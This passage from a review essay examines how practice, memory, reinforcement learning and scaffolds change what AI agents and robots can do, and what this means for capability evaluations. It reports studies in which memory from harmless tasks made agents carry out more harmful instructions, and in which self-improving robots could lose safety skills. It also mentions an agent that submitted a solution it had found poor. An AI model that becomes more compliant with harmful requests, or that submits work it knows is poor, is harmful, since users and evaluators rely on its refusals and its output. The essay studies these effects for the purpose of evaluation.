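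Critics might say that a better scaffold does the model's work for it, and a case in *ARC-AGI-3* seems to support this. Researchers at Duke University, who had seen three of the public games, built a scaffold that let a model search its history with code. The foundation then tested the scaffold with Opus 4.6 on the other public games. The model's score rose from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game but stayed at 0% in another. The foundation concluded that scaffolds built for particular games do not carry over to new ones.

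But the game on which Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% was not one of the three. The scaffold therefore helped with at least one game that its builders had not seen, though it failed to help with another. This shows that the benefit was uneven, which is a weaker conclusion than the foundation's. Scores can also mislead, because without the scaffold an evaluator would have recorded a complete failure on a game that the same model could play nearly as efficiently as a person.

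The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet has since ruled out scaffolds that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge about it, but that he accepts general settings any customer can use. The foundation now publishes results for both of its scaffolds. For a release decision, results from the second are usually more relevant, because OpenAI uses the same two settings in ChatGPT and Codex.

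### Gains that depend on order and chance

Practice doesn't always help. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, tested ReasoningBank and Agent Workflow Memory on web browser tasks, such as finding a product in an online shop. Their agents, which mostly used GPT-5 Mini, went through a long series of different tasks and saved notes after each one. The researchers gave the note-writing part of the system the true outcome of each task, so it did not have to infer whether the agent had succeeded.

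On WebArena, a set of 812 such tasks, the agent completed 54.8% without memory. With ReasoningBank it completed 56.3%, a gain of 1.5 points that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). Agent Workflow Memory lowered the result slightly, to 54.1%.

These runs used the default task order, which starts with the easy tasks. Without memory, the agent completed about 75% of the first tasks but less than 40% of those after the first 150. Starting with easy tasks gives an agent a chance to collect correct notes before it needs them, but real users will not sort their requests from easy to hard. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, the agent scored 4.5 points lower with ReasoningBank than with no memory.

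Memory also made results less predictable. On 180 tasks that involve GitLab, a website for managing software projects, three runs with the same setup differed by up to 4.4 points without memory and up to 7.8 with ReasoningBank. An accident early in a run gets into the notes and influences what the agent does later. The spread was larger with memory in 17 of 24 comparisons, though three runs are too few to measure it precisely.

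In one such accident, a map website sometimes failed to load, so the agent fell back on a formula for the straight-line distance between two points on a globe. This occasionally gave an acceptable answer, so the agent saved it as a strategy. The earlier in a run it saved the strategy, the more often it later used the formula instead of the website's route planner. In other cases, the agent saved advice to use programming interfaces that its browser could not reach.

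Ye and colleagues tried to prevent this by giving the agent more information when it wrote its notes, including the scoring criteria, error messages from the website and a list of things to leave out. In one shuffled order, this raised ReasoningBank's result from 49.8% to 52.7%, still below the 54.8% the agent scored without memory.

These findings agree with Learn2Play Bench where the two studies overlap, despite the large gains reported in that paper. Li and colleagues also found that GPT-5 Mini gained nothing from ReasoningBank (−0.4) or Agent Workflow Memory (−2.9). It did gain from full records, which were not among the two methods Ye and colleagues tested. Kimi K3 and Opus 5, unlike GPT-5 Mini, gained from ReasoningBank. So part of the failure on the web tasks may come from combining a small model with methods that depend on good summaries.

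The other difference is how much there was to learn. A model trained on a lot of text about websites already knows most of what it could learn from a note. The original studies of the two methods reported gains of 3.6 and 7.2 points on WebArena with older models. GPT-5 Mini, in a newer scaffold and without memory, did slightly better than the best of those older agents did with memory. In Learn2Play Bench, a model could not have known from its training which dishes the king liked.

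### Safety after harmless practice

Practice can also make an agent more willing to carry out harmful instructions. Zhao and colleagues had seven models store experience from harmless web and household tasks, without changing their weights, and then gave them harmful instructions. After practice, every model carried out more of these instructions on all three tests. On a test of browser agents, the share rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

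When Zhao and colleagues replaced the experience with extra instructions of the same length, results on the browser test stayed close to those before practice, so longer prompts do not explain the change. They argue that the notes describe how to get things done and never when to refuse, so reading them makes an agent more inclined to act. Retrieving more notes strengthened the effect. Storing examples of refusals reduced it, but also made the agents refuse some harmless requests.

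Part of the increase in unsafe behaviour was a gain in competence. In some cases the notes only helped the model format its commands correctly, where formatting errors had previously kept it from completing the task. In these cases the model had not become more willing to do harm. They accounted for 39% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's changes from safe to unsafe behaviour on the household test, but only 9% on the browser test.

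These are older models, and newer ones may behave differently. But if the effect persists in newer models, a safety test of an agent with an empty memory could overestimate how often it will refuse after weeks of ordinary use.

### New abilities, hidden abilities and poor interfaces

An agent's best score in a series of five or ten Learn2Play Bench episodes, with nothing carried over between them, shows what it could achieve in several independent attempts. This gives a simple check of whether practice created abilities or uncovered them.

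| | Best score, nothing carried over | Best score, full records | Average score, nothing carried over | Average score, full records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 54.7 | 63.3 | 31.9 | 48.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.4 | 60.9 | 36.6 | 48.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 48.7 | 48.7 | 30.5 | 37.3 |

In Li and colleagues' experiments, practice raised the average score more than the best score, and GPT-5 Mini's best score did not change. So in most cases, an agent without memory could sometimes do nearly as well as a practised one, and practice made good results more frequent. Much of this improvement would count as elicitation by Li and Liu's criterion, under which training only elicits what a model could already produce in a realistic number of attempts.

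The check is imperfect because the agents could remember what had happened earlier in the same episode, so even an attempt without carry-over included some practice. An agent that cannot learn during an episode would be a better baseline, but in a game with hidden rules it could do little more than guess.

Knowing the rules was not always enough to play well, either. In a game about a haunted inn, Opus 5 had worked out which guests must not have certain rooms or neighbours, but it filled the safe rooms too early and had nowhere to put the last guest. In the next episode, it kept suitable rooms free. It had learned to plan around the rules, although a better prompt might have brought out the same planning.

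The large differences on ARC-AGI-3 are most consistent with a poor interface. The standard scaffold lacked a good record of the model's own experience. Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with the same keys and pictures, so the controls were not the problem. Evaluators can correct the scaffold before release, without weeks of practice.

With its history restored, Astra still had to learn each game by playing it. In the foundation's checks, random play of up to a million steps was not supposed to complete any level after the first, so luck can't explain the scores. The better scaffold uncovered an ability to learn, and Astra then used that ability to gain knowledge that was not in its weights. A test that measures only final performance cannot separate these two effects.

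The same results suggest that some abilities that appear only after practice may not need much of it. Astra learned the games within a single playthrough, in fewer actions than most people needed. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since reached 100% with the scaffold that preserves reasoning. For interfaces as simple as these, a test that lets the agent play to the end and keeps its history intact may already include most of the practice the agent needs.

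A robot arm or a company's software can take much longer to learn than a game, and feedback is often slower and less reliable than a final score. Li and colleagues' longest scored series was ten episodes. Ye and colleagues followed agents through hundreds of tasks, but these were all different, so the agents never practised one task for long. Neither study shows whether an agent that has stopped improving after ten attempts would start improving again after a hundred.

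## Experiments on language agents and robots whose weights change with practice

Saving notes does not change an agent's weights. A developer can instead train the weights on the agent's own attempts, so that the agent no longer has to look up what it has learned. This can take thousands of attempts, far more than the five or ten episodes in Li and colleagues' text games. If a model's weights are public, its users can also train it after release.

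### How reinforcement learning on a tool works

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training makes the behaviour that earned a reward more likely. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) used this method to train a seven-billion-parameter language model to answer questions with a search tool. For each question, the model could search ten paragraphs, of which two held the evidence and eight were distractions. It wrote a thought and a query, read the paragraph that came back, and then searched again or answered, for at most five rounds.

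One training step went like this:

1. The model made eight attempts at each of two questions.
2. Each attempt earned 1 if its final answer was correct and 0 if not.
3. The training program compared each attempt's reward with the average for that question.
4. It adjusted the weights so that the text of better-than-average attempts became more likely and the text of worse ones less likely, with a penalty for moving far from the original model.

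After 1,000 steps, the model had gone through 200 training questions ten times and made 16,000 attempts. This took about 55 hours on a single graphics processor.

If two of the eight attempts at a question succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above the average and each failure is 0.25 below it. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that question. Training of this kind therefore needs an occasional success, which is one reason to suspect that it only makes existing abilities more reliable.

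### Whether training adds abilities

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found strong evidence for that suspicion. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, without tools. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, an original 32-billion-parameter model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts.

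An invented example shows how this can happen. The original model solves problem A on 10% of attempts and problem B on 2%. Training raises its success rate on A to 60% but lowers it on B to zero. On a single attempt, the trained model averages 30% across the two problems and the original averages 6%. With 128 attempts, the trained model is almost certain to solve A but never solves B, so it averages 50%. The original is also almost certain to solve A and has a 92% chance of solving B, so it averages 96%.

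With so many attempts, a model might reach a right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in one set. The original model had solved 25 of these problems, 24 of them with at least one valid line of reasoning. They concluded that training had shifted the models towards some solutions they could already find and away from others. Training a model on a stronger model's answers did extend the range of problems it could solve, and they suggested that interaction with an environment over many turns might do so too.

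Other researchers have since found cases where reinforcement learning went further, even without tools. For *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) invented a programming language, based on an old computer game about sorting robots, that could not have been in any model's training data. On one family of problems, a four-billion-parameter model never wrote a fully correct program in 128 attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning also failed, because there were no successes to reward.

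Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test a program passed. Once the model had improved slightly, they went back to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps, the model still solved fewer than 1% of the problems. Then its success rate rose sharply, and it ended at 100%. An evaluator watching only the first 400 of those steps might reasonably have given up. In separate tests of transfer, Sun and colleagues trained models to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. These models did well on harder problems and new combinations of skills, but poorly on problems that needed an unconventional solution.

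In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a model from scratch on known rules for shortening strings of letters, so they could see what it was learning. For example, "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", so the model can reduce "bae" to "bc" and then to "a". During reinforcement learning, it earned a reward only for reaching the right final letter in the right format. It began to combine steps it had already learned, going straight from "bae" to "a". These combined steps became common after about 5,000 rounds of training and outnumbered the basic ones by about round 12,500.

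On the 32 hardest test problems, the original model failed all 1,024 attempts at each, while the trained model could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. This apparent new ability may partly reflect a length limit. The model could write only 256 tokens, and the hardest problems were too long to solve within that limit one basic step at a time. With more room, the original model might have solved some of them that way. In training, the model learned shortcuts made from steps it could already perform.

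### Counting attempts and rounds separately

A pass@k score counts attempts regardless of their length, but an agent can do more in an attempt with five rounds than in an attempt with one. For example, to answer "What is the nationality of the director of Film X?", an agent has to find the director's name before it can search for the nationality. If each attempt allows only one search, more attempts will not help unless the agent guesses or already knows part of the answer.

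Zhai and colleagues therefore introduced PASS@(k,T), the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds when each has up to T rounds of interaction. They estimate it separately for each value of T, using the formula from the Codex paper.

The capability boundary at T is the set of problems that the model would solve at least once in unlimited attempts of length T. Training causes an expansion if it adds at least one problem to this set. It causes an efficiency improvement on a problem if the model could solve the problem both before and after training, but is more likely to solve it in a single attempt afterwards.

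Taken literally, this definition of expansion is almost impossible to satisfy. A language model assigns nearly any text a tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts it would produce nearly every answer. In practice, Zhai and colleagues counted a problem as inside the boundary if the model solved it at least once in 64 attempts.

The researchers tested the original model and two versions trained further on 200 questions. For the first, they built a worked search for each question from the dataset's notes on where the evidence was, and the model learned by imitating these searches. The second practised on the same questions by reinforcement learning. Each test set had 100 new problems.

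| Problems solved at least once in 64 attempts | Original | Trained by imitation | Trained on its own attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search tool | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Questions needing two separate searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Questions needing two linked searches | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On the linked questions, the model trained on its own attempts solved five that the original could not and failed one that the original had solved. The imitation model gained three and lost seven. With a single attempt, the original scored slightly higher than the practised model, at 36.3% against 33.5%. The two were about level at four attempts, and the practised model's lead grew with further attempts. Yue and colleagues had found the opposite pattern.

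In all five newly solved questions, the original model had found the right first paragraph but then gone wrong, for example by searching for the wrong name. The practised model made nearly the same first search but copied the name it needed from the result, so it had mainly learned to use what it found. Zhai and colleagues describe this as giving more weight to strategies the model already had, which fits poorly with their claim that training taught it new capabilities.

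### Learning from one's own attempts

The two trained models differ much as Held and Hein's active and passive kittens did. Both models trained on the same questions, but only one did its own searching. Of the ten linked questions that only one of the models solved, that model solved nine and the imitation model solved one. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time.

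But the models differed in their training data as well as in who did the searching. The imitation model saw 200 successful searches, while its counterpart made 16,000 attempts, many of them failures. The carried kitten, by contrast, saw roughly what its partner saw. A fairer comparison would train the passive model on 16,000 attempts made by another learner, with the same rewards.

Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained a copy of their model on only the successful attempts it made. This copy improved faster at first than the one that also learned from failures, but then levelled off while the other kept improving. The copy trained only on successes tried plenty of shortcuts, but many broke the rules, and it learned any invalid shortcut that occurred in a successful attempt. Making its own attempts was therefore not enough to keep the model improving, and much of the benefit may come from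 comparing failures with successes.

### How much the search experiment can show

The gain over the original model is small, with five questions gained and one lost. If training had made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time. On the mathematics problems, three were gained and three lost even though the boundary stayed the same size. The score on linked questions was also only 78 at training step 850, compared with 81 at the end. The experiment was a single run with one fairly small model, which searched ten paragraphs rather than the web.

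Failing 64 times also doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem. If it has a 1% chance on each attempt, it will fail 64 times in a row 53% of the time. At 95% confidence, 64 failures rule out only success rates above about 4.6%. The original model may therefore have been able to solve some of the five "new" questions. Under Li and Liu's criterion, which is based on what a model could already produce in a realistic number of attempts, these might count as elicited.

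A larger follow-up adds evidence that training on interactive tasks can extend what models can do. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models with four and eight billion parameters on four kinds of task. The trained models stayed ahead as the number of attempts grew, but the results for the larger model show that their advantage depended on the number of turns per attempt.

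| Share solved within eight attempts | Original, a quarter of the turns | Trained, a quarter of the turns | Original, all turns | Trained, all turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a grid of ice and holes | 34.0% | 31.9% | 58.5% | 78.0% |
| Writing programs | 42.8% | 31.5% | 56.8% | 66.5% |
| Calling software functions | 4.8% | 3.8% | 37.8% | 45.0% |
| Querying databases | 29.8% | 27.0% | 40.8% | 49.4% |

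With a quarter of the turns, the trained model did worse on every task, even though its instructions included the number of turns left. A test limited to that many turns would have made practice look harmful.

To find the reason, Zhu and colleagues put the smaller model in identical situations before and after training. On the ice task, the trained version chose the better next move in only 43% of them. After the researchers inserted a mistake, it chose the better move in 66%, and it finished the task 51% of the time, compared with 39% for the original. It had become better at recovering from errors, which takes extra turns. This skill is little use where a mistake cannot be undone, as with some financial transactions. When Zhu and colleagues varied the number of turns during training, the models did better under tight turn limits and no worse when they had many turns.

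The researchers also found that the original model rated the trained model's individual actions almost as probable as its own, but that the trained model was much more likely to produce a whole successful sequence. If a task needs twenty suitable choices in a row and a model makes each with a 50% chance, it will succeed about once in a million attempts. If training raises each chance to 90%, it will succeed 12% of the time. The original model could already make each choice, but no practical number of attempts would have revealed that it could complete the task. On long tasks, whether training counts as expanding a model's capabilities or making it more efficient can therefore depend on how many attempts the evaluator can run. In either case, a release decision needs to account for the 12% success rate.

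### How a robot learns about its own body

A robot has to predict how its commands will move its body. An engineer can supply this information, or the robot can learn it by moving and watching what happens. Take an arm with two joints that moves across a flat table. If the upper part has length a, the lower part has length b, and the joints are at angles θ₁ and θ₂, the hand is at

x = a cos θ₁ + b cos(θ₁ + θ₂)

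y = a sin θ₁ + b sin(θ₁ + θ₂)

Suppose the robot can measure its joint angles but has not been given the lengths of its upper arm, a, and forearm, b. It holds the arm straight, and its camera shows the hand 50 centimetres from the shoulder, which gives only the total length. It then bends the elbow by a right angle, and the hand appears 30 centimetres forward and 20 to the side, so a is 30 and b is 20. Now it can predict positions it has never tried. For example, with the shoulder at 30 degrees and the elbow at 60, the hand should be about 26 centimetres forward and 35 to the side.

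Real robots have more joints and less precise sensors, so they fit such a model to many movements. If the model's predictions later stop matching what the camera shows, a part may have bent or worn, and the robot can refit the model. Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson demonstrated this in 2006 with a four-legged robot. It inferred its own structure from its movements, used that model to work out how to walk, and found a new gait after the researchers removed part of a leg.

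Such a model mostly contains knowledge about the interface. The robot could have got a and b from an accurate drawing of the arm without any practice, and the scaffold that Lou and colleagues gave their robot supplied similar information. A drawing cannot show damage that happens after it is made.

Yujin Tang and David Ha modelled *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer* (2021) on sensory substitution. In an ordinary neural network, each input has a fixed place. If the third input always carries a cart's speed, for example, swapping it with the fifth usually makes the network fail. Tang and Ha instead sent each input to its own identical copy of one small network, so no copy had a fixed role. Each copy also received the agent's previous action and could work out what its input meant from how the input changed. Another part of the system combined the copies' outputs regardless of their order.

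Agents built this way could keep balancing a pole on a simulated cart after researchers shuffled the inputs mid-run. The agents' weights did not change at that point, so they adapted through short-term memory. They adapted much faster than people using a sensory substitution device, who need hours, but their task was easier. The shuffled inputs contained the same information as before, whereas a person who receives camera images through the skin gets a far cruder picture in an unfamiliar form.

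### Robots that practise a task

The company Physical Intelligence builds models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how one of these models practised. The model first trained on tens of thousands of hours of human demonstrations on many robots, then on demonstrations of the particular task. Next, the robot tried the task itself. People marked each attempt as a success or a failure, and in some attempts an expert took over by remote control to correct a mistake.

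A second network learned from all of these attempts to estimate how many steps remained until success. The system used its estimates to judge each action:

advantage = rewards over the next N steps + later estimate − current estimate

Each step counts as −1, so an estimate of 100 remaining steps counts as −100. Suppose the network estimates 100 remaining steps, and ten steps later it estimates 80. The advantage is −10 − 80 + 100 = 10, because the robot is ten steps ahead of the first estimate. If the second estimate is 105, the advantage is −15. The system labelled actions with a high enough advantage as positive and the others as negative, and trained the robot's model on both, so the model could learn from failed attempts what to avoid. When the robot later performed the task, the system always set the label to positive.

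| Task | Practice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | Two rounds of 300 attempts, without corrections | Success above 90% after the first round; 50% more items per hour after the second |
| Assembling cardboard boxes | Two rounds, each with 600 attempts alone and 360 with corrections | Twice as many boxes per hour; about 90% success at folding and at labelling within ten minutes |
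| Folding one T-shirt with the collar facing up | Two rounds of 600 attempts, without corrections | 97% success |

Practice also more than doubled the number of espressos the robot made per hour and roughly halved its failures. The same was true of folding laundry from a mixed pile, in tests on button-up shirts. Amin and colleagues ran the espresso robot for 13 hours straight and had another robot fold laundry in an unfamiliar home for more than two hours.

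In box assembly, the robot completed fewer boxes per hour after the first round of practice, and its rate doubled only after the second. A test that stopped after the first 960 attempts would have found that practice made the robot slower, although its success rate had already risen.

Most of these gains are in efficiency, since the robots could already do the tasks to some extent after the demonstrations. The method is not designed to find entirely new solutions. Amin and colleagues say the robot explores mainly through human corrections and random variation in its movements. People also had to judge the attempts and reset the scene, so a robot in a customer's kitchen would not improve this way by itself.

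### Robots that succeed without practising

The successor model, which Physical Intelligence released in April 2026, shows how one model can learn from the practice of others. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) trained a single model on data that included its predecessors' practice. They labelled the data with speed, quality and any mistakes, so that the model could learn from poor attempts without copying them. Without further training on individual tasks, it matched the specialists that had practised making espresso, assembling boxes and folding laundry, and was faster at the last two.

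A tester would record these results as first-use performance, but another model had already done some of the practice. When Ai and colleagues left out the data from robots working by themselves, the new model did worse on all of these tasks.

Another experiment tested whether skills could transfer to a different robot. Most of the laundry data came from a pair of light arms. The new robot had two longer and much heavier industrial arms, and nobody had collected any laundry data with it. It folded shirts successfully 80% of the time. Ten expert operators, who averaged 375 hours of experience controlling robots remotely, succeeded 80.6% of the time when they first tried to fold shirts with the same arms.

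The robot did more than copy the movements in its training data. People using the light arms often approached the cloth at an angle, while the industrial arms gripped it from straight above, which suited their shape better. But the model had already trained on the cloth task with the light arms and on other tasks with the industrial arms, such as putting a bag in a backpack. Only the combination was new, so the result is weaker evidence about how a model would handle an actuator it has never used.

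Experience with a task still helped after broad training. Ai and colleagues report success rates often above 90% on tasks from the training data, but about 60–80% on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. They note that with so much data, they cannot always tell which tasks are new.

For longer new tasks, such as loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, a plain request was not enough, but a person could talk the robot through the task with instructions like "open the air fryer". Ai and colleagues then used records of this coaching to train a part of the system that gives the instructions itself. Afterwards the robot could do the tasks alone about as well as with a coach, without anyone demonstrating the movements. It could already make the movements and had lacked only the right sequence of instructions, which is good evidence that the experience uncovered an ability more than it created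 one. Before this training, a test without a coach would have missed that ability.

### Improvement after a robot is deployed

Most humanoid robots cannot yet improve through use in this way. The survey *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, September 2026) reports that developers typically train a humanoid's control system beforehand and freeze it when the robot goes into use. Robots produce images, force measurements and records of their failures every second, but most discard much of this data. As a robot's parts wear, its sensors drift and its owner's home changes, it may well perform worse.

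Nguyen and colleagues count a change as self-evolution only if it comes from the robot's own experience, lasts, and results at least partly from a process that the robot can start by itself. These criteria require more autonomy than Physical Intelligence's practice setup, in which engineers chose the tasks and retrained the model in batches. The change can affect perception, memory, planning or the robot's model of its body, not only the weights for controlling movement.

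Developers increasingly make such changes in small, removable add-on modules rather than in the main weights, which makes a bad update easier to undo. But according to the survey, existing systems do not explicitly prevent an update from erasing a skill that safety depends on, and most safeguards overlook changes to the body model. For example, as a robot gets better at carrying boxes, it could gradually get worse at stopping when someone steps in front of it.

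To detect this, Nguyen and colleagues propose following a robot over time and measuring how fast it adapts, how much it forgets, how badly it performs during the change and how often it becomes less safe. They found no benchmark designed for humanoids that improve themselves. Physical Intelligence's attempt counts and success rates come from practice that its own staff supervised, and nobody has comparable figures for humanoids left to learn in ordinary use.

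## Experiments that change the scaffold around a model

A released system can also improve without practice when someone rewrites its scaffold. The weights stay the same and the agent has learned nothing, but its first attempt with the new scaffold may succeed where every earlier attempt failed. To a user, this looks much like an ability gained through practice. The difference matters to an evaluator, who can test a better scaffold before release if one already exists.

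Scaffolds can raise performance in several ways. A better command does in one step what used to take five. Clearer feedback reveals errors while the model can still fix them. A planning stage makes the model order the work before starting, and extra attempts let it choose the best of several answers.

As with training, small improvements at each step compound over a long task. An agent that gets each of twenty steps right 95% of the time would complete the whole task 36% of the time. If clearer error messages let it repair half of its mistakes, that rate would rise to 60%.

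### Redesigning a command line for a model

In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) designed an interface for a language model the way software companies design interfaces for people. They tested it on SWE-bench, a benchmark where an agent must fix reported bugs in real software projects and the projects' own tests check the result. Agents usually did such work through an ordinary Linux command line, which has no simple command for changing a few lines in the middle of a file and gives no warning when an edit breaks the program.

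The new scaffold added commands for searching, viewing and editing files. A search listed at most 50 matches, and if there were more, the scaffold prompted the model for a narrower search. The viewer showed 100 numbered lines at a time. The editing command replaced a range of lines and displayed the result, but if the change would have caused a syntax error, the scaffold discarded it and displayed the error. The scaffold also kept only the last five command results in full and cut each earlier one to a single line.

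OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo solved 18.0% of 300 tasks with this scaffold and 11.0% with the plain command line. Yang and colleagues then changed one part of the scaffold at a time.

| Change to the scaffold | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 18.0% |
| No editing command | 10.3% |
| Editing command without the error check | 15.0% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| Search that shows one match at a time | 12.0% |
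| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| Full history kept | 15.0% |
| No worked example in the instructions | 16.3% |

The search that showed one match at a time was based on editing programs for people, and the model did worse with it than with no search commands at all. The model tended to look at every match in turn until it ran out of budget or room in its context, whereas a person would probably have given up and typed a narrower search.

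The smaller differences in the table could be due to chance, since three percentage points is only nine tasks. Removing the editing command led to 23 fewer solved tasks, which is harder to attribute to chance.

Yang and colleagues developed these commands by watching the agent fail on a small, separate set of examples and fixing the problems. The designers, rather than the agent, learned from these repeated attempts, though the agent benefited. They built the scaffold around GPT-4 Turbo, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus solved 13.0% of the tasks with it. They did not report Claude's score with the plain command line, so it is unclear how much of the benefit carried over to a second model.

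### The size of the gains up to 2025

A gain of seven points on one benchmark is hard to compare with a gain of ten on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore converted such gains into training computation:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

The gain from an improvement is C′/C, where C is the computation used to train the model and C′ is the computation it would take to train a model that does equally well without the improvement. For example, Toolformer, a small model that had learned to use a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on some tests of mathematics and factual knowledge. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, so the gain on those tests was more than 20.

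Most of the improvements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed raised performance as much as using more than five times the training computation would, and some as much as using more than 20 times. Few of these figures concern scaffolds in the narrow sense, though they are often quoted as evidence of what scaffolds can do. Toolformer, for example, needed extra training. The survey covered three kinds of scaffold but had enough data to estimate the gain from only one, an agent that could plan, try again and learn from its mistakes. On a programming test, its gain was equivalent to more than ten times the training computation, but it cost about 80 times as much to run. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments themselves and had little confidence in any single estimate, and the models are now several generations old.

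METR separated the effect of training from that of the scaffold in a 2024 study with 195 agent tasks. With the same simple scaffold, the raw version of GPT-4 succeeded on about 5% of the tasks and the version OpenAI had trained to follow instructions succeeded on 30%. METR reports the gain as 26 points before rounding.

METR then tried to improve the scaffold by adding tools for browsing and editing files, rewriting the prompts, and having a second model choose the best of eight possible actions at every step. Success rose to 38%, but the eight-point gain was not statistically significant. Two popular public scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's simple one.

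METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to improve an agent dramatically once its developer has trained it well. The contrast with the raw model is probably somewhat overstated, since METR had spent only a day or two on prompts for that model.

A much larger gap appeared with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) gave the model a simple scaffold with a command line, a Python interpreter and an editing tool. It solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, which consists of 500 tasks checked by people. The same model had solved 62.2% with the best public scaffold known to use it.

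An evaluator who tested the model only with the simple scaffold would have reported about half of what it could do. But Pimpale and colleagues note that the best scaffolds often contain knowledge of the benchmark, such as separate prompts for finding the fault, writing tests and trying again. Part of the difference may therefore not carry over to other kinds of work.

### METR's comparison with specialised scaffolds

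Anthropic and OpenAI now develop coding scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex, for their own models. The blog post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* criticises METR for not testing with these scaffolds. It attributes much of the improvement in AI coding between April and December 2025 to them rather than to better models. If that is right, METR's simpler scaffolds would make models look weaker than they are.

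METR checked this in February 2026. Its usual measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR compared two pairs:

- Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a plain loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again.
- GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, which generates several possible actions at each step and carries out the one that copies of the model rate highest.

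METR repeatedly resampled its results at random and recalculated the time horizons. Claude Code came out ahead of ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, while Codex came out ahead of Triframe, METR's own scaffold, in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Earlier tests with other Claude models had not shown major improvements from Claude Code either.

METR considered whether it had put the specialised scaffolds at a disadvantage. It fixed a fault that had rejected correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks. It also raised Opus 4.5's budget in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens, which barely changed the result.

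The transcripts suggest one reason why these scaffolds did not do better. People mostly use them interactively and check the work as it goes along, but nobody was there to check it in METR's tests. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more, although there was no user to reply. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code submitted its solution even after discovering at the last step of its plan that the solution was poor.

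The result is evidence against a large advantage for the specialised scaffolds, but it can't rule out a small one. METR agreed, in a reply to *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, that its confidence intervals are large. It also thinks small changes to Claude Code and Codex, such as telling the agent not to give up early, might have helped moderately.

Despite this result, users may still have been right about their own work, because a scaffold can make a person and a model more productive together without improving what the model does alone. However, Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025 alongside a major update to Claude Code, so users who noticed a sudden improvement could not easily tell which had caused it.

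### Comparisons with repeated runs

Other figures from 2026 seem to contradict METR. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of a harder coding benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, with a standardised scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code. It also cites differences of up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified.

Scores can also change between runs with the same scaffold. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested models on 15 customer-service tasks. GPT-4o's success rate varied between 40% and 67% depending on the scaffold, a difference of four tasks. But rerunning Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the same scaffold changed its success rate from 73% to 87%, a difference of two tasks.

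In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) tested seven models with three scaffolds: Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line. They used reruns with the same scaffold as a baseline. On 45 of the hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of 13% of tasks in the median comparison. Rerunning the same scaffold also altered 13%, while changing the model altered 26%.

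With 45 tasks, such a test would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time, so Liu and Han ran four of the models on 445 other tasks. On average across those models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent were 0.2 points apart, and given the data, an average difference of more than two points was unlikely.

There were exceptions with OpenCode. It did eight to nine points worse than the other two scaffolds on the larger set with the model Qwen3.8-27B, but 14 points better than mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. So a scaffold that helps one model may hold back another. The scaffolds differed more consistently in cost than in success. With one model, Claude Code cost three to four times as much as OpenCode without solving detectably more tasks.

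*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found much the same with three models and three scaffolds on 642 tasks. Success rates with the best and worst scaffolds differed by 0.9 percentage points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. The choice of scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in success and failure, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task. But GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved at least 95% of the tasks with every scaffold, so a better scaffold could not have raised their scores much. The difference was largest for Inkling, which solved 84–92%.

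### Larger differences outside coding

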